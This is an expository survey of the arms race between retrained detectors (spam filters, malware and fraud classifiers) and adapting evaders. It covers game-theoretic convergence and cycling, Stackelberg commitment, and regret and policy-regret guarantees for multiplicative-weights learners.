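# Repeated Retraining of Detectors Against Adapting Evaders: Convergence, Cycling and Advantage

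## Detectors, evaders and the retraining loop

A detector is a classifier that labels items as malicious or benign, such as a spam filter, malware scanner or fraud model. An evader is anyone who alters malicious items so that the detector labels them benign. Operators retrain their detectors on the evasions those detectors missed, evaders change what they send in response, and this repeats for as long as both sides have a reason to continue. Security researchers call this an arms race. It may converge, cycle or leave one side with an advantage, depending on how each side updates and how quickly.

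Most machine learning assumes stationarity, which means that the data a classifier sees in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Evaders deliberately break that assumption, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) points out. A detector that did well on last month's data may therefore do badly on this month's, and its success gave evaders more reason to change.

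### One turn of the loop

In spam filtering, for example, an operator trains a filter on past mail and deploys it. Spammers work out which messages get through and rewrite the ones that don't. Some rewritten messages reach inboxes, where users or analysts mark them as spam, usually after some label delay (the time between seeing an item and learning whether it was malicious). The operator adds these labelled messages to the training data, retrains the filter and deploys it again. Each pass through these steps is a round, and the time between successive deployments is the retraining interval.

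Biggio and colleagues give a one-word example. A spammer learns that the filter treats "cheap" as a sign of spam and writes "che4p" instead. When the operator retrains the filter on the new messages, "che4p" enters its dictionary and the spammer needs another spelling.

Besides retraining on more data, the operator can add features, and sometimes a new feature turns the disguise itself into evidence. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004), described spammers who broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation and bogus formatting tags. To counter this, some filters removed the clutter before scanning the text and then counted it as a further sign of spam, so spammers did worse against those filters with the trick than without it.

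Image spam shows a longer run of the loop. In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with text-recognition software and signatures of known spam images. Spammers then defeated both by adding random noise to the images, and researchers responded with classifiers that used visual features. Image spam declined after that. The new classifiers may have contributed, but Biggio and colleagues call the cause debatable, since images also took spammers more time to generate and more bandwidth to send. Spammers may have abandoned images for that reason, so the decline alone does not show that the detectors won.

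Recurring patterns also need careful interpretation. Fawcett tracked weekly word frequencies in one archive of spam from 2002. Words like "free" and "click" came and went throughout the year, the vocabulary of a Nigerian money scam surged in a single week, and "christmas" peaked around Christmas. Some of these changes had nothing to do with filters. When an old pattern returns, evaders could have gone back to a trick the detector no longer catches, or the pattern could be seasonal.

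### Reactive and proactive races

The loop described so far is reactive, because the operator waits for an evasion and then learns from it. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns* that a reactive defence cannot prevent attacks that nobody has seen before. In a proactive race, the designer runs the loop before deployment and plays both sides. The designer writes down assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change, simulates the resulting attacks, fixes the weaknesses they expose, and repeats.

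Simulating the attacker does not end the reactive race, but Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) argue in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that it delays each step. Evaders have to spend more effort to find a weakness, so the system should stay secure for longer with less frequent human intervention. The length of the delay depends on how closely the simulated attacker resembles the real one. In *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) found that effective defences often require the defender to know which manipulations the attacker can make, and that the effectiveness of training on simulated attacks is limited by the defender's ability to find the strongest attack. A simulated race can therefore converge in the laboratory while real evaders keep adapting in ways the simulation left out.

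### Game theory in plain words

Game theory describes situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A player's best response is the move that gives the best result against the other side's current move. In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. The analysis is the same if the two payoffs always add up to some other constant. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel. Real spam filtering is general-sum because, as Fawcett observes, discarding a legitimate message usually harms the user far more than letting a spam message through, and the spammer gains nothing from the lost message.

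A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each possible move, as when a guard flips a coin to decide which door to check. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly mixed, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The study of repeated retraining has to explain how the players reach an equilibrium, because the definition does not cover this.

### The two-channel game

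The smallest game with the relevant structure is a version of matching pennies with one detector, one evader and two channels, A and B. The detector can watch only one channel at a time, and the evader sends each item through one channel. If the detector is watching that channel, it catches the item and scores 1. Otherwise, the item gets through and the evader scores 1.

Suppose that both start on A and that each side, when its turn comes, plays its best response to the other's current position.

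| Move | Who changes | Detector watches | Evader uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nobody | A | A | detector catches the item |
| 1 | evader | A | B | item gets through |
| 2 | detector | B | B | detector catches the item |
| 3 | evader | B | A | item gets through |
| 4 | detector | A | A | detector catches the item |

After four moves, or two rounds, both sides are back where they started, and the sequence repeats forever. In each of the four positions, exactly one side gains by switching, so no position is stable. The same cycle results if both sides update at the same time, because the side that is already winning does not switch.

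The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If the detector watches A with probability *p*, it catches an item sent through A with probability *p* and one sent through B with probability 1 − *p*. The evader picks whichever option has the smaller probability of being caught, so the detector makes that probability as large as possible by setting *p* = 1/2. By the same argument, the evader should use A with probability 1/2. The detector then catches half of the items, so the value of the game is 1/2.

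In the cycle, too, each side uses each channel for two of every four moves, so the long-run frequencies are one half each, the same as the equilibrium mix. But at equilibrium neither side can predict the other, while in the cycle the detector's position is perfectly predictable, and an evader who knows it can get every item through.

The match between average play and the equilibrium also depends on symmetric payoffs. Suppose an item that gets through is worth 1 to the evader, but using B reduces its payoff by 0.5. The evader still gains by leaving a watched channel, so replying to the last move produces the same four-move cycle, and the detector still watches each channel half the time. In equilibrium, however, the detector watches A three quarters of the time, because the evader is indifferent between the channels only at that frequency (1 − 0.75 = 0.75 − 0.5).

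### Moving first

Evaders can probe a detector once it is deployed, so in one sense the detector always moves first. Game theorists call a game a Stackelberg game when a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) describes spam filtering this way. The learner chooses a model, anticipating that the spammer will modify messages with full knowledge of it.

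In the two-channel game, a leader that commits to a fixed channel catches nothing, while one that commits to an even mix catches half, the same as at equilibrium. More generally, the minimax theorem implies that moving first in a two-player zero-sum game is no disadvantage for a player who can commit to a well-chosen mix. Roughgarden (2018) explains this with rock-paper-scissors in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*.

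An operator who commits to a mixed strategy has to randomize afresh for each item. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that committing to a mixed strategy differs from choosing at random which fixed strategy to commit to, because in the latter case the follower sees the result before moving. If an operator picks a detector's strategy at random at each retraining and then leaves it in place for a month, evaders have a month to find out which one was picked.

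In general-sum games, committing to a strategy before the other player moves can help. In Conitzer's example, the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. With the leader's payoff listed first, the payoffs are (1, 1) for Up-Left, (3, 0) for Up-Right, (0, 0) for Down-Left and (2, 1) for Down-Right. If both move at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower plays Left and the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing Down with probability just over one half, the follower still prefers Right and the leader's expected payoff rises to nearly 2.5.

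Plain retraining forgoes this advantage. An operator who fits the detector to the last round's evasions reacts to the evader without allowing for how the evader will respond to the new detector. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) treats a learner that leads and a learner that follows as separate settings with separate equilibria. A detector in the retraining loop partly leads and partly follows, and much of the disagreement between models of the loop comes from which role they assign it.

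### Four ways the loop can turn out

The strategies in use may settle, with the deployed detector and the evasions actually sent approaching an equilibrium. This is called last-iterate convergence. It happens in the two-channel game if the cost of using channel B exceeds 1, the full value of getting an item through. An evader on channel A then stays there even while the detector watches A, so both sides stop changing their strategies and the detector catches everything. This resembles the cost explanation for the decline of image spam.

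It can also happen that only the averages settle. In fictitious play, each side replies to the other's entire record instead of its last move. In the retraining loop, this corresponds to an operator training on all the data collected so far. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, ran fictitious play on matching pennies for twenty thousand steps. Each player's frequency of heads came to 0.5025, but the players kept switching moves, in longer and longer runs, and at every step an opponent who knew the current move could win outright. Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game. Unlike replying to the last move, fictitious play also approaches the equilibrium frequencies under lopsided payoffs when each side has two choices, apart from some degenerate cases. With a cost of 0.5 on channel B, the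 detector's frequency on A would approach the correct three quarters.

Convergence on average is little use to an operator who deploys only the newest detector. To benefit from it, the operator would have to keep the old versions and pick one at random for each item. This is one reason that, as *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes, researchers have shifted from studying convergence on average to studying convergence of the last iterate.

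The strategies may instead cycle, returning near earlier ones without settling. Their time averages may still converge, as they do in the two-channel game, but they need not. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) explain why the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium when best responses to the past record follow a stable four-move cycle. An earlier theorem by Krishna and Sjöström shows that this fails for longer cycles in two-player games whose equilibrium mixes all the moves. The classic case is a three-by-three game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. Play cycles through six positions, the time spent at each grows geometrically with every lap, and the averages never converge. Detectors and evaders with more options than in the two-channel game can therefore cycle without their average strategies converging.

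Finally, one side may win, meaning that it does lastingly better than the equilibrium value. It can do so through speed alone. In the four-move cycle, items get through from the moment the evader switches until the detector catches up, and the detector catches them from then until the evader switches again. If the evader takes time *e* to reply and the detector takes time *d*, the detector catches a share *e*/(*e* + *d*) of the items. This share is one half when both are equally fast. If the evader replies in one day and the detector in six, the detector catches only one item in seven. Both sides still spend exactly half their time on each channel, so their frequencies are the same whichever side is ahead.

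Such an advantage is different from one built into the rules of the game. Suppose there is a third channel, C, in which the detector catches a quarter of the items whatever it watches. The evader can hold the catch rate to a quarter by always using C, so the value of the game falls from one half to one quarter, and faster retraining cannot raise it. The detector's equilibrium mix is no longer unique, because it can watch A with any probability from one quarter to three quarters. Moon (2026) constructs this payoff table in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* and proves that in games of this kind, fictitious play without prior beliefs never settles on one of these mixes, however the player breaks ties. The detector's frequencies approach the permitted range and then keep drifting, so the catch rate may be steady while the detector's behaviour is not.

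### Three kinds of evidence

Theorems and models show what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether real evaders fit them. Some results hold for every possible evader, such as bounds on a detector's regret (its total loss minus that of the best single fixed detector on the same items). In controlled experiments, researchers use working detectors and real data and can change one thing at a time, but they have to supply the evader. Measurements from deployed systems capture evaders with money at stake, but they rarely come with a comparison group and they miss any evasion that nobody labelled.

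## Theorems on detectors that keep regret low

Regret compares a detector that changes over time with the best single detector in hindsight, on the items that actually arrived. Suppose an operator has *N* candidate detectors. Let ℓₜ(*i*) be the loss of candidate *i* in round *t*, for example 1 if it would have misclassified the item and 0 otherwise, and let *pₜ*(*i*) be the probability with which the operator uses it. After *T* rounds the regret is

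*R*(*T*) = Σₜ Σᵢ *pₜ*(*i*) ℓₜ(*i*) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(*i*).

The first term is the operator's expected total loss. The second is the total loss of the best candidate, which nobody can identify until the end. A detector has low regret if *R*(*T*)/*T* shrinks to zero whatever the evaders send.

### Following the best rule so far

In the two-channel game, the candidates are "watch A" and "watch B". An obvious way to learn is to deploy whichever would have caught more of the items sent so far. This rule is the detector's side of fictitious play, and regret theorists call it follow-the-leader.

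An evader who knows the record can work out which channel the detector will watch next and use the other. If the detector watches A when the records are tied, the evader sends the first item through B. Watching B now has the better record, so the evader sends the second item through A, which restores the tie, and the pattern repeats. Every item gets through. The evader uses each channel half the time, so either fixed rule would have caught half of the items, and the regret is *T*/2.

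The same evasion works against any detector whose next move the evader can compute. Adding candidates can widen the gap between the detector and the best candidate. If the evader can always find an item that only the deployed candidate misses, the detector misses all *T* items, but those misses are divided among the *N* candidates, so at least one candidate missed no more than *T*/*N*. Blum and Mansour, in a textbook chapter on regret, call follow-the-leader the "very weak greedy algorithm" and use it only as a starting point.

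Follow-the-leader does well, however, when the data come from a stable source. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) bounds the method's regret by the number of times a new candidate overtakes the leader. With a stable source the overtaking soon stops, but an evader can keep it going indefinitely.

The fixed rule's score of one half is hypothetical, because an evader facing a detector that always watched A would have used B every time. Regret holds the items fixed and so leaves out that reaction, which policy regret includes.

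### Multiplicative weights

An operator can avoid this trap by randomising and by shifting the probabilities gradually. The multiplicative weights method gives every candidate the same starting weight and uses each with probability proportional to its current weight. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, analysed a version called Hedge, with the update rule

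*wₜ₊₁*(*i*) = *wₜ*(*i*) × β^ℓₜ(*i*),

where β is a number between 0 and 1. A candidate that was right keeps its weight, and a candidate that was wrong has its weight multiplied by β.

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at 1 if each candidate starts at 1/*N*. In each round the total shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − (1 − β) × (the operator's expected loss in that round). If the operator's total expected loss is *L*, the final total is therefore at most exp(−(1 − β)*L*). But the total can't be smaller than the weight of the best candidate alone, which is β^*L\**/*N* if that candidate's total loss is *L\**. Putting the two together gives

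*L* ≤ (*L\** ln(1/β) + ln *N*)/(1 − β).

If the detector lost a lot, the total weight would fall too low for any good candidate to remain. With β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln *N*/*T*)), the bound becomes *L* ≤ *L\** + √(2*T* ln *N*) + ln *N*. Regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round goes to zero.

For 365 rounds of the two-channel game, the allowance above the best fixed rule is about 23 items. One of the two rules must have missed 182 or fewer, so the operator expects to miss at most about 205, compared with all 365 for follow-the-leader. The allowance depends on the number of candidate rules only through its logarithm, so adding many more rules raises it only slightly.

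The guarantee holds even if the evader knows the weights, as long as the random draw for each item stays hidden until the evader has moved. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) explains that, without randomisation, an operator who follows the weighted majority of the candidates can make about twice as many mistakes as the best candidate, and no deterministic method can improve on that factor in general. The paper also describes multiplicative weights as a soft version of fictitious play, since it favours whatever has done well in the past without committing to it entirely.

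### A reactive defender with a budget

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, use this method to ask whether a defender who only reacts to attacks can match one who plans ahead. They model a system as an attack graph. Each vertex is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step an attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a path from a fixed starting vertex, and the attacker collects a reward at each vertex along it.

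In each round, the defender divides a budget *B* among the edges. If edge *e* receives *d*(*e*), an attacker pays *d*(*e*)/*w*(*e*) to cross it, where *w*(*e*) is the edge's attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. Spending on an edge makes it more expensive to cross but never blocks it. The attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which edges the attacker used and their attack surfaces. The attacker's profit is the rewards minus the costs.

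The defender never sees the rewards and doesn't know an edge exists until somebody attacks through it, so it spends nothing at the start. After each attack, it counts the attacks that have used each known edge, divides that count by the edge's attack surface *w*(*e*), and raises 1/β to the resulting power. It then splits the budget in proportion to these weights. A β close to zero would put almost the whole budget on the edge with the highest adjusted count, which is follow-the-leader again. Barth and colleagues instead let β rise toward 1 over time. With 100 known edges of attack surface 1, one more attack through an edge multiplies its weight by about 1.16 after 365 rounds and by about 1.05 after 3,650.

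Their main theorem covers every sequence of attacks, rational or not, and every fixed division of the budget, including the best one that a fully informed planner could have chosen. The attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds its average profit against the fixed division by at most

*B*√(log|*E*|/(2*T*)) + *B*(log|*E*| + mean of 1/*w*)/*T*,

where |*E*| is the number of edges. The defender can do without the rewards because the comparison uses the same attacks on both sides, so the rewards cancel and only the costs differ. The mean of 1/*w* is the price of discovering edges late, since the first attack through each one meets no defence.

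With 100 edges, *B* = 1 and *w* = 1 throughout, the bound works out as follows.

| Rounds | Square-root term | log\|*E*\|/*T* | Late discovery | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 0.079 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.095 |
| 3,650 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.027 |

Whether 0.095 is small depends on the attacks. If attackers use the same single edge every time, the best fixed division charges them 1 per attack and the reactive defender charges at least 0.905 on average. If all 100 edges instead lead straight from the start to separate targets and attackers spread themselves evenly, the best fixed division charges only 0.01 per attack, so a gap of 0.095 doesn't guarantee that the reactive defender charges anything. The bound falls to 0.01 only after about 24,000 rounds, each of which is one attack. A busy system could reach that number in days, but a company that suffers one serious intrusion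 a month would need about 2,000 years.

The exact constants also deserve some caution, because for the same choice of β, the 1997 bound of Freund and Schapire has a square-root term twice as large as the one Barth and colleagues use. With the larger term, the totals would be about 0.174 and 0.052, but the rate of improvement would be the same.

No reactive method can beat that rate in general. Barth and colleagues show this with two parallel edges and an attacker who chooses between them by coin toss. Past attacks contain no information about the next one, so every defender has, on average, half the budget on the edge that is attacked. But by chance one edge receives roughly 0.4√*T* more than half of the attacks, and a planner who knew in advance which edge that was would have put the whole budget there.

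### When reacting beats planning

The theorem compares the reactive defender with a planner who knows everything about the system. Reacting can be much better than planning with wrong or missing information. In one of Barth and colleagues' examples, a single vertex among many identical-looking ones holds all the reward. A planner who can't tell them apart has to spread the budget evenly, which multiplies the attacker's return on its costs by the number of vertices, compared with the best defence. The reactive defender learns from the attacks which vertex holds the reward.

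In another example, the best plan depends on what the attacker wants. A satellite office holds a reward of 1, the headquarters holds 10, and the defender has a budget of 9. If attackers maximise profit, the defender should spend all 9 on the headquarters, which leaves a profit of 1 at either place. If they maximise return on cost, that plan is disastrous because attacking the satellite office is free. The defender can use the same reactive algorithm against both kinds of attacker.

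Barth and colleagues prove a separate theorem for return on cost, but it can require an enormous number of rounds. With 100 edges and a single entrance of attack surface 1, their formula gives about 47,000 rounds to bring the attacker's return within 10% of its level under the best fixed defence. With 100 such entrances, it gives about 470 million. These numbers are sufficient, and the algorithm may need fewer rounds, but the theorem does not guarantee that result within the next quarter.

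Two conditions matter most when applying these results. No single attack may be catastrophic, because a defender who learns from attacks has to survive them. The budget must be liquid, meaning the defender can move it between edges without penalty. The proof also assumes that every attack surface is at least 1, which keeps the losses within a fixed range.

Barth and colleagues advise security managers to monitor attacks, to be able to redeploy quickly, and to learn from all past attacks without overreacting to the latest. They also recommend discounting older attacks exponentially, although their algorithm gives old and recent attacks the same weight. Discounting makes sense if attackers' habits change, but it requires a different guarantee.

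### From budgets to classifiers

The defender in this model allocates money rather than labeling items, so it never blocks a legitimate one, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to a retrained spam filter. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, cover classifiers by building a "mistake matrix" with a row for each candidate classifier, a column for each possible item, and a 1 wherever the classifier gets the item wrong. Running multiplicative weights on the rows keeps the expected number of mistakes within roughly a constant multiple of √(*T* ln *N*) of the best candidate's. An operator who minds false alarms more than misses can assign false alarms a higher loss, provided that every loss stays within a fixed range, a condition that corresponds to "no catastrophic attack" in the money-allocation model.

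The candidates have to be fixed in advance, and there can't be too many of them. Suppose they are all the thresholds on a spam score between 0 and 1. An adversary who controls scores and labels could place each item in the middle of the range of thresholds that have made no mistakes so far, and toss a coin for its label. Any detector would get half of the items wrong on average, yet some threshold would get them all right. If thresholds are stored to 32 bits, the adversary can do this for only 32 items. Real evaders have less power than this adversary because they don't choose which legitimate mail arrives, but the example shows why an infinite family needs some other limit on its richness. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) proves an optimal regret bound for such families against a worst-case adversary.

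The method is also hard to apply to modern classifiers. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, ln *N* is about 22 million, and nobody can keep a weight for each setting of the parameters. Realistically, an operator would keep, say, 20 trained detectors and learn how to mix them. The theorem then bounds the mixture's regret only against the best of those 20, not against the best network that training could have found.

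The update also requires labels, because it uses the loss of every candidate, including the ones that the operator didn't deploy. The operator can compute these losses by running all the candidates on the item, but only after learning its true label. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), which develops an online learner for a game of this kind, assumes that the defender can observe after each classification whether the item was an attack and of what type. An operator who learns about a filter's mistakes only when users complain has much less information. The basic theorem also assumes that labels arrive before the next round.

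Finally, the operator must be able to change the mixture freely, as with the liquid budget, and to draw a new detector at random for each item. Barth and colleagues' defender needs no random draw because it can split its money, but a filter does because it can only deliver a message or not.

### What low regret buys

In a zero-sum game, low regret protects the operator about as well as an equilibrium strategy would. Let *v* be the value of the game, here the fraction of items that get through when both sides play optimally. The operator has a mixed strategy that loses at most *v* per round on average, whatever the evader does. The best candidate in hindsight does at least as well as that mixture on the items that arrived, so a low-regret detector loses at most *v* plus its average regret per round, as Freund and Schapire (1996) show. The operator doesn't have to solve the game or even know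 its payoffs.

The bound on *v* holds for every sequence of moves, so it covers evaders who react to the detector. The guarantee is stronger if they play badly. For example, if an evader in the two-channel game used A for 70% of its items out of habit, a low-regret detector would eventually miss at most about 30% of its items.

Arora and colleagues show that if one side uses multiplicative weights and the other always plays its best response to the current mix, the average of the first side's mixes and the frequencies of the second side's moves each approach an equilibrium strategy. By their formula, reaching an error of at most 0.05 in the two-channel game takes about 1,100 rounds. The mixes played in each round need not settle, however, and two regret-minimising players can keep cycling.

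But low regret is no use if every candidate is poor. If an operator facing the image spam of the mid-2000s had only candidates that read text, the operator and every candidate would miss every image, and the regret would be zero. Better learning over the old candidates only brings the operator closer to the game's current value, while a new feature or data source can change that value. Adding candidates also raises the regret bound only slightly. Going from 20 detectors to 40 raises the square-root term by about 11%.

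### When the best detector changes

A single fixed detector is often a weak standard of comparison over a long period. Suppose an evader sends 1,000 items through channel A and then 1,000 through B, and the operator uses multiplicative weights with β = 2/3. By the time of the switch, "watch A" has so much more weight than "watch B" that it takes another 1,000 items to bring the two level. The detector misses almost everything in the second half, but its regret is only half an item because each fixed rule also misses 1,000.

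Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compared the learner with a sequence of candidates that may change *k* times. After the usual reweighting, their best-known method, fixed share, takes a small fraction α of each candidate's weight and divides it equally among the others. This keeps every candidate's weight high enough to recover quickly. With α = 0.01 in the example above, the detector favours B after eight items, and its expected number of misses over the whole run is about 70 of the 2,000 instead of 1,000. Most of those 70 occur because the detector always leaves a small probability on the wrong channel.

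The guarantee allows more regret than the one for a fixed detector, as can be seen by treating every schedule of detectors as a separate candidate. Two rules, 3,650 rounds and up to four changes give about 15 trillion schedules, which raises the 1997 bound on regret per round from 0.02 to 0.14. Fixed share achieves a guarantee of this kind with one weight per detector, so the operator never has to list the schedules. For some loss functions, Herbster and Warmuth prove a much smaller bound on total regret, of order *k* log *N* + *k* log(*T*/*k*).

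The operator has to choose α, and a good choice depends on how often the best detector changes. According to *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019), Luo and Schapire removed the need for this tuning in 2015. Barth and colleagues report that their result also extends to a planner who reallocates the budget a fixed number of times, but omit the proof.

All of these guarantees weaken as changes become more frequent. If *k* grows in proportion to *T*, for instance because evaders make a different detector best every week, the allowance per round no longer shrinks to zero. In the four-move cycle, a schedule that switched channels with the evader would catch everything. But that schedule switches every other move, so the bound on regret against it is too large to guarantee anything.

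## Theorems on evaders that react to the detector

### Oblivious and adaptive evaders

An oblivious evader makes the same sequence of moves whatever the detector does, like a spammer who sends a new batch of templates every Monday and never checks which ones arrive. An adaptive evader responds to the detector's past behaviour, for example by sending test messages to its own inbox and rewriting the ones that land in the spam folder. Regret is a poor measure against adaptive evaders because it doesn't account for how they would have reacted to a different detector.

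Let *x₁*, …, *xₜ* be the detectors deployed up to round *t*, and let *fₜ*(*x₁*, …, *xₜ*) be the loss in round *t*, a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on all of them. With an oblivious evader it depends only on *xₜ*. The regret relative to a fixed detector *y* is

E[Σₜ *fₜ*(*x₁*, …, *xₜ*) − Σₜ *fₜ*(*x₁*, …, *xₜ₋₁*, *y*)],

where E averages over the operator's random draws. In the second sum, *y* replaces only the current detector, and the history stays as it was. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that no operator could be in this position. The evaders would have to react to the detectors on record while the operator secretly used *y* all along.

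The guarantee for multiplicative weights still holds for this quantity, as Peng and Rubinstein (2023) note in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*. The proof uses only each candidate's loss in the current round, so how the evader produced those losses doesn't matter. However, an operator needs more memory when the evader adapts. Peng and Rubinstein get vanishing regret against an oblivious evader with memory that grows only polylogarithmically in the number of candidates *N*, but they prove that about √*N* is both necessary and sufficient against an adaptive one. For a million candidates, that is roughly a thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors.

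### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed a different comparison, which they call policy regret:

E[Σₜ *fₜ*(*x₁*, …, *xₜ*)] − min over *y* of Σₜ *fₜ*(*y*, …, *y*).

Here *y* fills every position, so the second term is what a fixed detector would have lost if evaders had reacted to it from the start. The two measures are equal when the evader is oblivious. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) warn in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that published √*T* bounds against "adaptive" adversaries are easy to misunderstand, because they apply to ordinary regret.

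In the two-channel game, suppose the evader always uses the channel that the detector didn't watch in the previous round. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) uses an adversary of this type, which causes no loss in the first round. Below are the average results for three simple detectors over 1,001 rounds.

| Detector's rule | Items missed | Regret | Policy regret |
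|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each round | 500 | 0 | −500 |
| Alternate between A and B | 0 | −500 | −1,000 |

By the ordinary measure, the coin-tossing detector does no better than a fixed rule, but it misses half as many items as either fixed rule would have missed if the operator had actually used it. The first row shows that low policy regret can also be worthless. The detector that always watches A misses almost everything, yet its policy regret is low because any other fixed detector would miss almost everything too.

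Ordinary regret can also be low because the operator's own choice makes every alternative look bad. Suppose one filter setting drives spammers to send images, which no candidate setting can read, while under a milder setting they would have kept sending text, which the filter mostly catches. An operator who keeps the first setting misses all the spam but has zero regret, because every candidate misses the same images. Policy regret counts the loss because it compares the operator's results with those the milder setting would have achieved on the text spam it would have received.

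### An evader that never forgets

No operator can keep policy regret low against every adaptive evader. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an evader that reacts only to the first detector deployed. Suppose the operator deploys detector *y* in the first round with probability *p* > 0. The evader causes no loss in the first round. If the first detector was *y*, every later item gets through whatever the operator does; otherwise none does.

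The operator's expected loss is *p*(*T* − 1), while any fixed detector other than *y* would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is at least *p*(*T* − 1). Ordinary regret is zero, because all candidates do equally well from the second round onwards. With 20 candidates, at least one has a probability of 1/20 or more of being deployed first. An evader who knows the operator's algorithm can pick that candidate as *y*, which keeps the operator's policy regret at about 0.05 or more per round, however long the game runs.

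A real-world counterpart would be an early detector so weak that evaders gained something lasting, such as a large stock of trusted accounts. This case is close to the catastrophic attack that Barth and colleagues had to rule out.

Evaders can also cause lasting harm by tracking the learner. Exp3 is a version of multiplicative weights for an operator who learns only the loss of the deployed detector. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an adversary that runs its own copy of Exp3 and sets each candidate detector's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 currently gives it. With *N* candidates, each probability approaches 1/*N*, so the operator keeps losing about 1/*N* per round. If the operator had used any single detector throughout, the loss per round would have shrunk to zero.

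### Holding the detector still

The impossibility result depends on the evader having unlimited memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari address the case where the evader's moves depend only on the current detector and the previous *m*. They divide the *T* rounds into blocks of length τ, with τ greater than *m*, and keep one detector in place throughout each block. At the end of a block, the learning algorithm receives the average loss over the block and picks the next detector. Each block therefore counts as one round for the algorithm, which runs for only *T*/τ rounds.

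If the algorithm's ordinary regret over *J* rounds is at most *C*√*J*, then its regret over *T*/τ blocks is at most *C*√(*T*/τ). Each block contains τ real rounds, so the regret in real rounds is at most τ × *C*√(*T*/τ) = *C*√(*T*τ).

This still compares the operator with a detector *y* swapped into one block at a time, after a history of other detectors. But once *y* has been in place for *m* rounds, the evader remembers nothing else and behaves as if *y* had always been there. The two situations can therefore differ only in the first *m* rounds of each block, by at most 1 per round, which adds *mT*/τ. An incomplete block at the end adds at most τ. Altogether,

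policy regret ≤ *C*√(*T*τ) + *mT*/τ + τ.

Longer blocks leave fewer chances to learn, but with shorter ones the evader spends more of its time reacting to detectors that have already been replaced. Setting τ = *T*^(1/3) makes the first two terms *C* × *T*^(2/3) and *m* × *T*^(2/3), so policy regret per round goes to zero, though more slowly than ordinary regret per round.

For example, suppose there are two candidate detectors, the evader remembers one week, and rounds take place daily for ten years. The allowance below uses the 1997 Hedge bound as the learning algorithm's guarantee.

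| Block length | Cost of learning slowly | Cost of the evader's memory | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 232 | 2,555 | 0.76 |
| 73 days | 658 | 350 | 0.28 |
| 365 days | 1,612 | 70 | 0.46 |

Even with the best of these block lengths, the theorem's upper limit is 0.28 extra losses per day after a decade. The actual number may be much lower, but the guarantee is weak on the timescales that operators care about.

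An operator who knows *m* can improve on this by ignoring the first *m* rounds of each block when learning. Evaders are still reacting to the old detector in those rounds, so the rounds are misleading evidence about the new one. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that, with this change, the learning algorithm needs a guarantee only against oblivious evaders, and the bound grows more slowly with *m*.

No method can improve much on the *T*^(2/3) rate in general. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues construct losses with a memory of two rounds that force policy regret of at least (*T* − 1)^(2/3)/40, even if the operator can score every candidate on the items that arrived. Feng and Loh (2018) show in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* that a memory of one round is enough to force the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

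An operator can do better with more information. *Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage* (Anava, Hazan and Mannor, 2013) recovers the √*T* rate for a learner who finds out the loss that any sequence of its own recent decisions would have produced, assuming that the adversary fixes all the loss functions in advance. Scoring old candidates on today's mail doesn't provide this information, because it doesn't reveal what spammers would have sent if another filter had been in use. A designer who simulates evaders before deployment can compute these losses, but only for the simulated evaders.

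### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that keeping either policy regret or ordinary regret low can force the other to be high, so policy regret is not simply a stricter version of ordinary regret. Their construction uses rewards instead of losses, and each reward depends on the current move and the previous two. Suppose an operator has two detectors, and its reward is the share of items caught. If it used the same detector in the previous two rounds, it catches 60% by keeping that detector, or everything by switching, because the switch surprises the evaders. If it used different detectors in the previous two rounds, it catches nothing, whichever it uses now.

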